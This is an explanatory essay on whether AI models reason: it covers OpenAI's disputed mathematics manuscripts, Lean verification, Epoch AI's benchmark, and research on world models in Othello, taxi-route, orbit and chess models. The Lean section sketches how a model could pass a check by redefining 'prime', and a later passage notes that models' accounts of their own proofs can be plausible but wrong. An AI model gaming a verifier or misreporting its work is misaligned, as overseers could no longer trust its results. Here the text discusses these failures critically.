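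The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct problems including faulty proofs and citations.

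About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, so readers don't have to trust the model, but they still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. For example, a model could submit a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but define "prime" to include every whole number. Lean would accept the proof, but it wouldn't establish the claim about primes. Epoch AI prevents this by supplying the formal statement and rejecting any submission that changes a definition the statement depends on. A Lean proof also doesn't show whether somebody else proved the result earlier.

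A correct Lean proof may also differ from the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Because the proofs don't match, readers cannot rely on the Lean check to confirm the written argument.

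In late November independent verification was far from complete. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the October manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, perhaps serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He was mainly worried about the majority that had no Lean proof. This uncertainty matters less for the argument from novelty than for mathematics, because one correct proof of a problem that was really open is enough to show that a model can do more than recite solutions. Astra's results on Epoch AI's benchmark already include one.

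### Where the idea came from

A person can give a model the main idea in a prompt and leave it to fill in the details. OpenAI says that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that Sutherland advised treating the claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Epoch AI's results are stronger evidence on this point because Epoch AI published its testing software and ran the attempts itself.

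Ideas can also reach a model indirectly. OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour that it later linked to two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. They alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, although its solution followed a method similar to theirs, according to Scientific American. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said it had not seen their work before they released it. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

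Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility affects the argument's first premise, because a search of published papers cannot reveal an idea that a model learned from private conversations. The rumour may also have helped, since people who believe a problem is within reach have a reason to devote far more resources to it. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on this problem.

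### What a new proof leaves open

A new proof can consist entirely of old techniques. An example is Astra's proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. A tree is a connected network without loops. According to the conjecture, a network of n points joined by m lines contains every tree with k points if m is greater than (k − 2)n/2. The case k = 3 is easy to see. If four different pairs among six people shake hands, someone must have shaken hands with at least two others.

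The proof counts the ways to arrange all the points in a row and then pick another point that is joined to the first. There are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways. If the network lacks some tree with k points, induction shows there are at most (k − 2)n! ways. So 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which simplifies to m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must therefore contain the tree.

Induction and counting the same thing in two ways are techniques that mathematics students learn. Astra very probably recalled them, but it had to work out how to combine them, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku combined two stored facts to get from Dallas to Austin. Combining known techniques therefore counts as derivation, but it doesn't show that a model can invent a fundamentally new one. Quanta Magazine describes a less routine case, in which an AI solved a problem using a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully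 applied to it before.

A model can't find a long proof just by trying possibilities blindly until one passes the check. If a proof has 50 steps and there are ten options for each, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences to try, while the agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote only about 10¹¹ tokens. The model must be good at choosing promising steps. The definition of reasoning that Nwadike and colleagues use also includes search. If a developer makes many attempts and reports only the successes, its model looks more capable than it is, which is why Epoch AI's count of failures is useful.

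None of this establishes that a model understands its proof. Someone who understands why the Erdős–Sós argument works should know where it breaks down. The conjecture would be false if it covered triangles, because four points joined in a square have four lines, above the formula's threshold of (3 − 2) × 4/2 = 2, but form no triangle. A tester could ask the model which step of its proof fails when a triangle replaces the tree, and whether the proof can be repaired for other shapes. Epoch AI's score depends only on whether the proof passes.

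The model's own account of its discovery is weaker evidence. OpenAI published the ten August results with a document in which the model reconstructs how it arrived at each proof (Willison, 2026). Such accounts can be plausible but wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers. The August document may be more accurate because it draws on the model's reasoning, but that reasoning is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the document against it.

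Human mathematicians would often fail a stricter standard, because they also combine known techniques, abandon many attempts and publish the ones that work. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that solutions to open problems often rearrange existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. Disqualifying such proofs would rule out much of published mathematics. Mathematicians also do not always see the best explanation of their own proofs, and others often find a clearer one later. Bloom did this for Astra's disproof of problem 1 by recasting it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

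A more reasonable standard is the ability to answer questions about a proof, as mathematicians routinely must when they present their work. Another demanding standard is finding good problems. The mathematician Daniel Litt says that in his own research, discovering the crucial intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. Epoch AI's benchmark doesn't test for this, because Bloom supplied the conjectures. Some of the questions in OpenAI's October release were so specialised that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. Infobae reported that OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

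## Why reasoning might require a world model

The solutions to open problems show that some language models can derive answers, but they don't show what a system needs inside it to do so. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that people carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and think by trying out actions on it. For example, someone who wonders whether a plank will hold their weight can imagine stepping on it without risking a fall.

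Such a model does not have to look like the thing it represents. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine made of pulleys and levers. Its parts rise and fall in the same rhythms as the tide, so it can show the height of the water on a future date.

### Mental models and formal rules

In *Mental Models* (1983), the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird developed this idea into an account of deduction in which people imagine a situation where the premises are true and draw a conclusion from it. They then look for another situation where the premises are true but the conclusion is false, and accept the conclusion if they find none. For example, if they are told that the fork is left of the plate and the plate is left of the knife, they picture the three in a row and see that the fork is left of the knife.

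The psychologists Martin Braine and Lance Rips defended the rival view that people reason by applying formal rules, such as "if x is left of y and y is left of z, then x is left of z." This rule works equally well for forks and for made-up objects called daxes, so someone can apply it without a model of what the words stand for.

Johnson-Laird used seats at a table to show where such rules fail. Suppose Ann sits on Ben's right and Ben sits on Carl's right. If they sit along one side of a long table, Ann is also on Carl's right, but at a small round table with three seats, she is on his left. Someone who pictures the seats notices this, while someone who only has the rule concludes that she is on his right. The student who runs Dijkstra's algorithm on a graph with a negative edge weight makes the same kind of mistake. A defender of rules can add a condition about the shape of the table, but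 the reasoner then has to work out which situations meet it.

Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird (1989) also found experimental support for mental models. They described arrangements of objects to people and asked how two of the objects were placed relative to each other. People made more mistakes when a description fitted two layouts than when it fitted one, even though the answer was the same in both layouts and did not take a longer proof by formal rules. These results concern human reasoning and don't show that every reasoner must use mental models.

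Logic gives a reason to doubt the stronger claim. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that, for a standard system of logic, formal rules can derive every conclusion that holds in all situations where the premises are true. A reasoner that applies rules can therefore accept the same arguments as one that examines situations. The proof checker Lean verifies proofs about prime numbers by applying rules to symbols, without a separate model of the primes. A program could also search for proofs by trying these rules in turn, which would count as reasoning under Nwadike and colleagues' definition.

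A defender of the constitutive claim could reply that this program tracks a domain, namely the formulas it has derived and what each rule would add to them. This reply preserves the claim but leaves it with little content, because almost any program that works in steps would then have a world model.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) developed Craik's idea mathematically in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*. A regulator is a device or organism that keeps something steady, as a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady. They claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. They concluded that a brain must form models of its environment if it is to keep an animal alive efficiently.

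The proof establishes much less than this. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it keeps the entropy of the outcome, their measure of how much it varies, as low as possible. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows such a regulator responds in the same way whenever the system is in the same state. Conant and Ashby treat this fixed pairing of states with responses as a model of the system.

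Suppose a heater runs on high on cold days, on low on mild days and not at all on hot days, and the room stays at 20 degrees. Its settings follow the weather, so calling them a model of the weather is at least understandable. But a very well insulated room might stay at 20 degrees with the heater always on low. The setting is then the same in all weather, yet it still counts as a model under the theorem. Low entropy also does not mean a good result, since a heater that kept the room at exactly 50 degrees would be just as successful by this measure.

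Other researchers have made similar criticisms. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes complaints that the definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Research on artificial life has also produced many simple agents that perform their tasks with no apparent model.

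Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a replacement that covers every good regulator. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer lists the environment states in which regulation will keep working, and treats the regulator as believing that the environment is in one of them. Virgo and colleagues showed that these attributed beliefs always change consistently as the regulator acts and receives input.

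Because the theorem is so general, the model may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open, so the theorem applies to it, but it has only one internal state and its supposed belief never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. Conant and Ashby had concluded that designers should always begin by building a model of the system. Virgo and colleagues reject this advice because the theorem applies even to a doorstop, and so does not show that a designer needs to build a model.

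### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove a result that would not apply to something as simple as a doorstop. They were responding to a long dispute about whether intelligent behaviour needs an internal model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can keep looking at it instead of representing it.

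The setting is an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in and chooses among at least two actions. The state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state, and these probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible events such as breaking a vase. A world model here is an estimate of all these probabilities with limited error.

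A goal is a state or action to be brought about now, in the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into sequences and alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot may have to make a series of repairs in the right order, or else find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The definition of a general agent has two parameters, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible chance is 60 per cent and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time. The agent must also always make the same choice in the same circumstances, but the definition places no other condition on how it works or how it was trained.

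Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.15 at depth 21 and 0.015 at depth 2,001. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. At depth 2,001, an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) still gives an estimate within about 0.05. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and a term proportional to 1/n.

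### Recovering a probability from an agent's choices

The proof is a method for extracting the probabilities. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens with probability 0.7. The robot must push the door ten separate times, and a tester lets it choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most k times or more than k times. The robot commits to a goal by its first action, such as turning left or right before it starts pushing, so the tester only needs to see that action.

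The robot cannot influence whether the door opens, so its best option is to choose the more likely result. The table shows the chance of each result.

| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | At most 8 |

As the tester raises k, a competent robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" between 6 and 7. Dividing 7 by the number of pushes gives an estimate of 0.7. The published algorithm subtracts 0.5 from 7 before dividing, which gives 0.65. If the robot always makes the better choice, this switch means the true probability is between about 0.645 and 0.742. More pushes would narrow the range.

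The robot doesn't have to be perfect. With δ = 0.1 it must still switch in the same place, because the worse option's chance of success is less than 90 per cent of the better one's. With δ = 0.5 it could switch one place too early or too late. Each push adds two sub-goals (reaching the door to push it and getting a particular result) and the first action adds one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. The tester recovers the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

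This method fails for agents that have only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues prove that any other method would fail too. Suppose two buttons open a door with the same probability. An agent that wants the door open in the next step does equally well with either button, whether the probability is 10 per cent or 90 per cent, so its choice gives no information about the probability. Such an agent can act optimally without a world model, though it may have one.

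Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of experience. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least trained agents and 0.034 for the most trained. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, and so none met the definition of a general agent. But the researchers had built the agents to plan with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, not that agents built without one acquire it.

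### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose partly at random and seldom see everything around them. In February 2026, Cifuentes extended the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" achieves its goal half the time whatever the probability is, so it always gets at least half of the best possible result while knowing nothing about the door. Below that limit, the agent must favour the likelier option when the difference is large enough, and the tester can look for the point at which its preference changes. If N is the number of tries and L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is at most

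√(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

For the door and ten pushes, this guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.32, even when δ is zero, compared with 0.14 for an agent that does not randomise.

The extension to hidden states is more surprising, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so the agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door often enough. The only decision that matters is the initial bet, and to bet well the agent has to know how likely the door is to open.

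This result depends on the tester stating goals in terms of the environment's true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing the environment. The result might also fail if agents were penalized for taking too long. The extension therefore offers limited support for claims about agents that must navigate with incomplete information.

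Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. A tester can offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. The robot's door fails to open on a single push with probability 0.3, so it opens three times in a row with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and four times in a row with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.240. An optimal robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. From these two choices alone, the tester can infer that the probability of the door opening on a single push is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

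### From the theorem to a world model

Richens and colleagues conclude that no one can train a general agent without its learning a world model, so developers can't avoid the difficulty of modelling the world by leaving an explicit model out of the design. To get from their theorem to the claim that reasoning requires a world model, an argument needs three premises:

1. Anything that reasons well can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals.
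2. The behaviour of anything that can achieve such goals determines an accurate model of its environment.
3. A system whose behaviour determines such a model has a world model.

The theorem establishes the second premise for environments that meet its assumptions. It improves on the good regulator theorem because the recovered model has to match the real environment, which rules out trivial cases such as a doorstop. The other two premises need separate support.

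The theorem is about agents that act, and its proof does not involve reasoning. Good reasoners may not be able to achieve many goals. For example, a system might solve logic puzzles well but be unable to control anything. A language model that answers a single question is more like an agent with only immediate goals, which needs no world model. The theorem is more relevant to a language model that works for hours on a piece of software, although such a model rarely sees the whole state of its environment and cannot always undo its actions.

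One could also treat proving a theorem in Lean as acting in an environment whose states are unfinished proofs and whose actions are the next steps. A tester could then recover from a very capable prover a model of what each step does to a proof. That model would not have to represent the fluids or networks that the proof is about, so recovering it would not decide between Johnson-Laird and the defenders of formal rules.

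The third premise is doubtful because information can be recoverable from a system's behaviour without being stored in a form that the system uses. For example, an engineer could study the door and write a table for the robot that lists "turn right" for every k up to 6 and "turn left" from 7 upwards. Anyone who read the table could infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, but the robot would only look up its next action and never use that probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it. Since a representation counts as a world model only if the system uses it, the theorem alone doesn't show that a general agent has one.

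The size of such a table partly supports the premise. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as 2 to the power of a number that itself grows exponentially. As with Block's machine, a table with an entry for each goal would soon be impossibly large, so the agent must calculate its choices from something more compact. The transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. However, the proof requires competence at only n of these goals for each probability, and a table could easily hold those. To learn whether a particular system uses a model, researchers have to examine and alter its internal states, as they have with language models trained on board games.

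The theorem also does not support the claim that a learner must acquire a world model before it can reason. Richens and colleagues write that a general agent must have "learned" its model, but their proof depends only on the agent's behaviour at one time, so it applies equally to a hand-programmed agent.

Even where a model is necessary, it can be very incomplete. Suppose the door has a 1 per cent chance of jamming on each push. The chance of no jam in ten pushes is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, so a robot whose model rules out jams makes the same choices in the ten-push test as one whose model includes the true figure. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with short horizons or high failure rates need to model only the more common transitions.

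Some knowledge is unnecessary even for an agent that achieves every goal as well as possible. If a lamp and a fan always switch on together, the agent can predict both without knowing whether one controls the other. It would need to know this if someone rewired the room. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier proof by two of them that adapting to a wide enough range of such changes requires a causal model. Understanding includes knowing how to adapt an answer when conditions change, so it may require a richer model than achieving many goals in a fixed environment does.

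Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that world models are normally incomplete. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and chooses only by its current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 1 it will exceed that rate on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. Because no such agent is competent at every goal, they replace the single guarantee with a separate one for each transition. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its behaviour determines an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, whatever it gets wrong elsewhere. Their certification procedure compares this estimate with the true probability, which the tester must therefore already know.

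Their example is an agent that carries out tasks on websites, where success often depends on a single step such as logging in. The agent needs to predict what that step will do, but it can still succeed if its predictions about pages it never visits are badly wrong. When the environment includes people, the important step may be someone's reply. Whether predicting that reply requires a theory of mind is a separate question.

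## Whether language models have world models

The theorem on general agents leaves open whether a system contains a world model that it uses, so researchers have looked for one inside several kinds of language model. People debating the results often conflate three claims. The weakest is that researchers can decode information about the world from a model's internal activity. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information. The strongest is that the information forms a coherent whole that supports new inferences.

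Decoding information from a language model's internal states cannot by itself establish that it has a world model, because the language model may not use that information. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the wrist, but the bones do not use the child's age. Using correct information is not enough either. Skemp's visitor, who has learned a few fixed routes through a town, uses correct information about the streets, but that information does not form a map. Whether a world model is coherent is a further question, because a system may use one that has gaps or is partly wrong.

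### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour. A list of moves does not show these changes, so to know which moves are legal, one has to work out the current colour of each disc on the board.

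Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of moves, with one of 60 symbols for each square a player can choose, and nothing in the data described the board. In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

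To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that begin on one particular square. Every game begins on one of four squares, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The new copy's error rate on sequences it had never seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read the state of every square from the model's activity. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got 1.7 per cent wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained model, so the probe was not just working out the board itself from traces of the moves.

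Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this board by editing it. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black may play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the researchers change the model's internal record of the white disc to black, but leave the input list of moves the same, the model should stop predicting that move unless another line makes it legal.

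Across 1,000 such edits, the model's predictions had an average of 0.12 errors when checked against the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The model could not have memorized the legal moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it uses a representation of the board to predict moves.

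*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed why the linear probes had failed. The model records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, and these labels swap after every move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 per cent of the squares correctly, compared with 75 per cent for "black", "white" and "empty". The researchers could then edit the model's representation of the board by steering, for example by adding the direction for "mine", which worked as well as the earlier, more complicated method. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers have looked for the wrong property.

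The result does not seem to depend on a particular network architecture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They concluded in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

### A board built from local rules

A person would work out the board by replaying the game and turning over the trapped discs after each move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it cannot replay up to 60 moves one after another. An interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), found that the model instead combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

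According to one of these rules, if someone has played on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the discs from B4 to D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. The model also predicts legal moves by detecting local patterns of discs. Othello has 1,036 local patterns that make a move legal, and the researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves.

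This resembles the patchwork of rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic. The model uses the rules to calculate the board, so finding them doesn't show that it has no internal board. Commenters on the report added that the contrast between rules and an algorithm may be misleading. An ordinary program that validates Othello moves also makes a long series of local checks when it runs, and a network with few layers has to make many of them at once. One commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. If so, they might be a single algorithm carried out in parallel.

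The rules limit what the model understands. Someone who knows how to play Othello knows that discs are trapped the same way everywhere, and could play on a larger board. But the report found separate neurons in the model for particular squares.

The model also does not always need the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the game goes on, fewer squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Edits to the model's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses both the board and the simpler rules.

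### Valid routes and an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a coherent world model. They describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

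They therefore propose two tests that compare longer continuations. If two routes lead a taxi to the same intersection, the same series of turns are possible after both, so a model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after either route. If the routes lead to different intersections, some continuation is possible after only one of them, and the model should accept it only after that route.

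Vafa and colleagues trained models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each model read the start, the destination and the turns so far, and predicted the next turn. Its predictions were valid nearly 100 per cent of the time, and a probe could often tell where the taxi was. But the map the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes looked little like Manhattan, with streets in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The models also often failed when the researchers forced the taxi to make detours.

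*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests with models trained on shortest routes. It compared ordinary training with a method that trains the model to predict eight turns ahead and to keep those predictions close to its internal states along the real route.

| Test | Ordinary training | Eight turns ahead | Perfect map |
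|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a valid route to the destination | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| A probe reads the current intersection correctly | 92.6% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Accepts the same continuation after two routes to one place | 10.8% | 14.3% | 100% |
| Recognises a continuation that is possible after only one of two routes | 21.0% | 20.1% | 100% |
| Completes a valid route despite occasional detours | 69.2% | 73.3% | 100% |

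For the detours in the last row, the researchers had a 1 per cent chance at each turn of replacing the model's preferred turn with another legal one. This reduced the share of successful journeys from 99.3 to 69.2 per cent, as one would expect if the model were like Skemp's visitor, who is lost after a single wrong turn.

### The map inside the taxi model

Someone who knows a town perfectly but has lost count of the blocks can make the same wrong turn as someone with no map. Tests of a model's output cannot distinguish these cases. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) therefore looks inside one of the taxi models, which Vafa and colleagues trained on random journeys.

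The researchers could read 99.6 per cent of the intersections from the model's activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The model also used this information. When they changed its record of the taxi's position to an intersection next to the destination, it predicted the turn that would complete the journey from there. This worked in at least one test case for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test.

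To test whether the model represented how the streets connect, the researchers inserted the record of an intersection, gave the model a turn to make, and checked which other intersection became most active. The correct intersection was the most active for 76.6 per cent of the streets and among the five most active for 93.3 per cent. This is far better than chance, since there were more than 4,500 intersections to choose from. The model also represented the direction of the destination. When the researchers disabled this representation, the model still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

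Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the errors to how the model keeps track of its position. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. If the pattern for the current intersection becomes weak, the pattern for another can become active and lead the model towards a turn that is legal there instead. This happens mainly on journeys unlike those in training. The start and destination were typically nine moves apart in training but 32 in the tests, and the model made an illegal turn on 8.5 per cent of the test journeys. Strengthening the correct pattern or removing interference from the others prevented many of these errors.

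The same explanation applies to the continuation test, where low scores reflected a difficult journey rather than confusion about where the two routes led. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection. In every pair, including 94 that failed the test, the model had recorded the correct intersection after both routes. When the researchers moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the model's record of the intersection was still almost always correct.

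These results are good evidence that the model has a largely correct map, but it is not a reliable guide. In a severe test with many forced detours, it still made an illegal turn on 25.6 per cent of journeys. The detailed analysis covers only the model trained on random journeys. Zhong and colleagues' low scores come from models trained on shortest routes, and those models may have learned less about the streets that such routes avoid.

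### Orbits without gravitation

A coherent model should also help with tasks that it was not built for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a follow-up to the taxi study. They trained a model on simulated orbits of planets, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explains such orbits by a force between two bodies:

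F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further to predict the force on a planet, then used a program to find a formula that fitted its predictions. The formula did not resemble Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. If the model had used the law of gravitation to predict orbits, its force predictions should have fitted the same formula in every sample.

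Accurate predictions do not require this law. Johannes Kepler published his finding that planets move in ellipses in 1609, almost 80 years before Newton explained why. Unlike Newton's law, Kepler's ellipses can't be used to work out how fast an apple falls. A model could similarly represent the shape of an orbit and the planet's place on it, which would be a world model of orbits but not of forces. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that the model's knowledge supports new inferences than against the claim that it has any world model.

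According to Beckmann and colleagues, the follow-up also found that models tend to group states with the same legal next moves, even when the states differ in other ways. Separating these states would do little to help a model that only has to predict the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model but point out an advantage. If the model mistakes one intersection for another with the same legal turns, its next turn is still legal, and it often recovers its position afterwards.

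### Searching for moves that cause mistakes

A chess model can make legal moves in nearly every ordinary game and still make illegal ones in positions that ordinary games seldom reach. To find such positions, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) built opponents designed to make a chess model break the rules (*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*). They call a model sound if its next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves.

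The researchers trained 24 models on six collections of 500,000 to 16 million chess games, some randomly generated and some played by humans or chess programs. In ordinary test games, the models with the most training data made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time. The strongest opponent played White and chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

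None of the models was sound. This opponent forced the four models trained on ten million random games into an illegal move in at least 97 per cent of games. An opponent that chose legal moves at random did so in 67 to 87 per cent, so many of the failures occurred even without a deliberate search. A game also gives a model many chances to make a mistake.

One model trained on 16 million human games seemed much safer at first, because the strongest opponent beat it in fewer than 40 per cent of games that began with familiar openings. After 60 random but legal opening moves, the opponent won 86 per cent of games. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model had looked sound because it steered games back towards familiar positions.

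They also found little connection between the board that a probe read from a model and the moves the model predicted. An opponent that tried to confuse the probe was often less successful at causing illegal moves than one that moved at random. When it did cause an illegal move in models with a lot of training data, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board as well, and the model made it even though the probe had the right board.

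A difference in methods may explain why this seems to conflict with the Othello results. Li and colleagues changed the internal board in several layers and found that the model's predictions changed. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, after which the model only has to turn its result into a prediction. A model could use a board in earlier layers and keep an unused copy of it in the last one. Soundness is also a very strict standard. A model that reads only a list of moves is like a person playing blindfold, and good players sometimes attempt illegal moves when they play this way.

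### Maps made of word associations

Researchers have also decoded facts about the real world from models trained on ordinary text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama 2. They described such representations as basic ingredients of a world model.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) argues that word associations could explain much of this result. He repeated the analysis with static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that record which other words each word tends to appear near. They involve no calculation about the sentence or name. For names of several words, he averaged the words' vectors. He also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people with the same name.

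The table compares the methods on about 6,000 places and 4,700 people not used to train the probes. R² is the share of the variation that a probe explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The two values for places are for latitude and longitude.

| Source of the information | R², places | Typical error | R², year of death | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
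| Average of static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Word associations contain this information because people write about neighbouring places in similar ways. Barenholtz found, for example, that the vectors for eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", while those for western places were closer to the names of American universities. A probe can estimate rough coordinates from these associations, even though none of the words gives a location.

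Llama 2 was clearly more precise about places, but most of its advantage over the averaged word vectors came from putting each place in the right country. Guessing the average position of the places in the correct country would give an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, Llama 2's estimates correlated only weakly with the true latitudes (0.35) and longitudes (0.23). When Barenholtz trained the probes on all but one continent and tested them on the one left out, every method did worse than guessing the average. A real map should allow better extrapolation, although the failure may have come from the probe, which had to learn how to read coordinates from the remaining continents.

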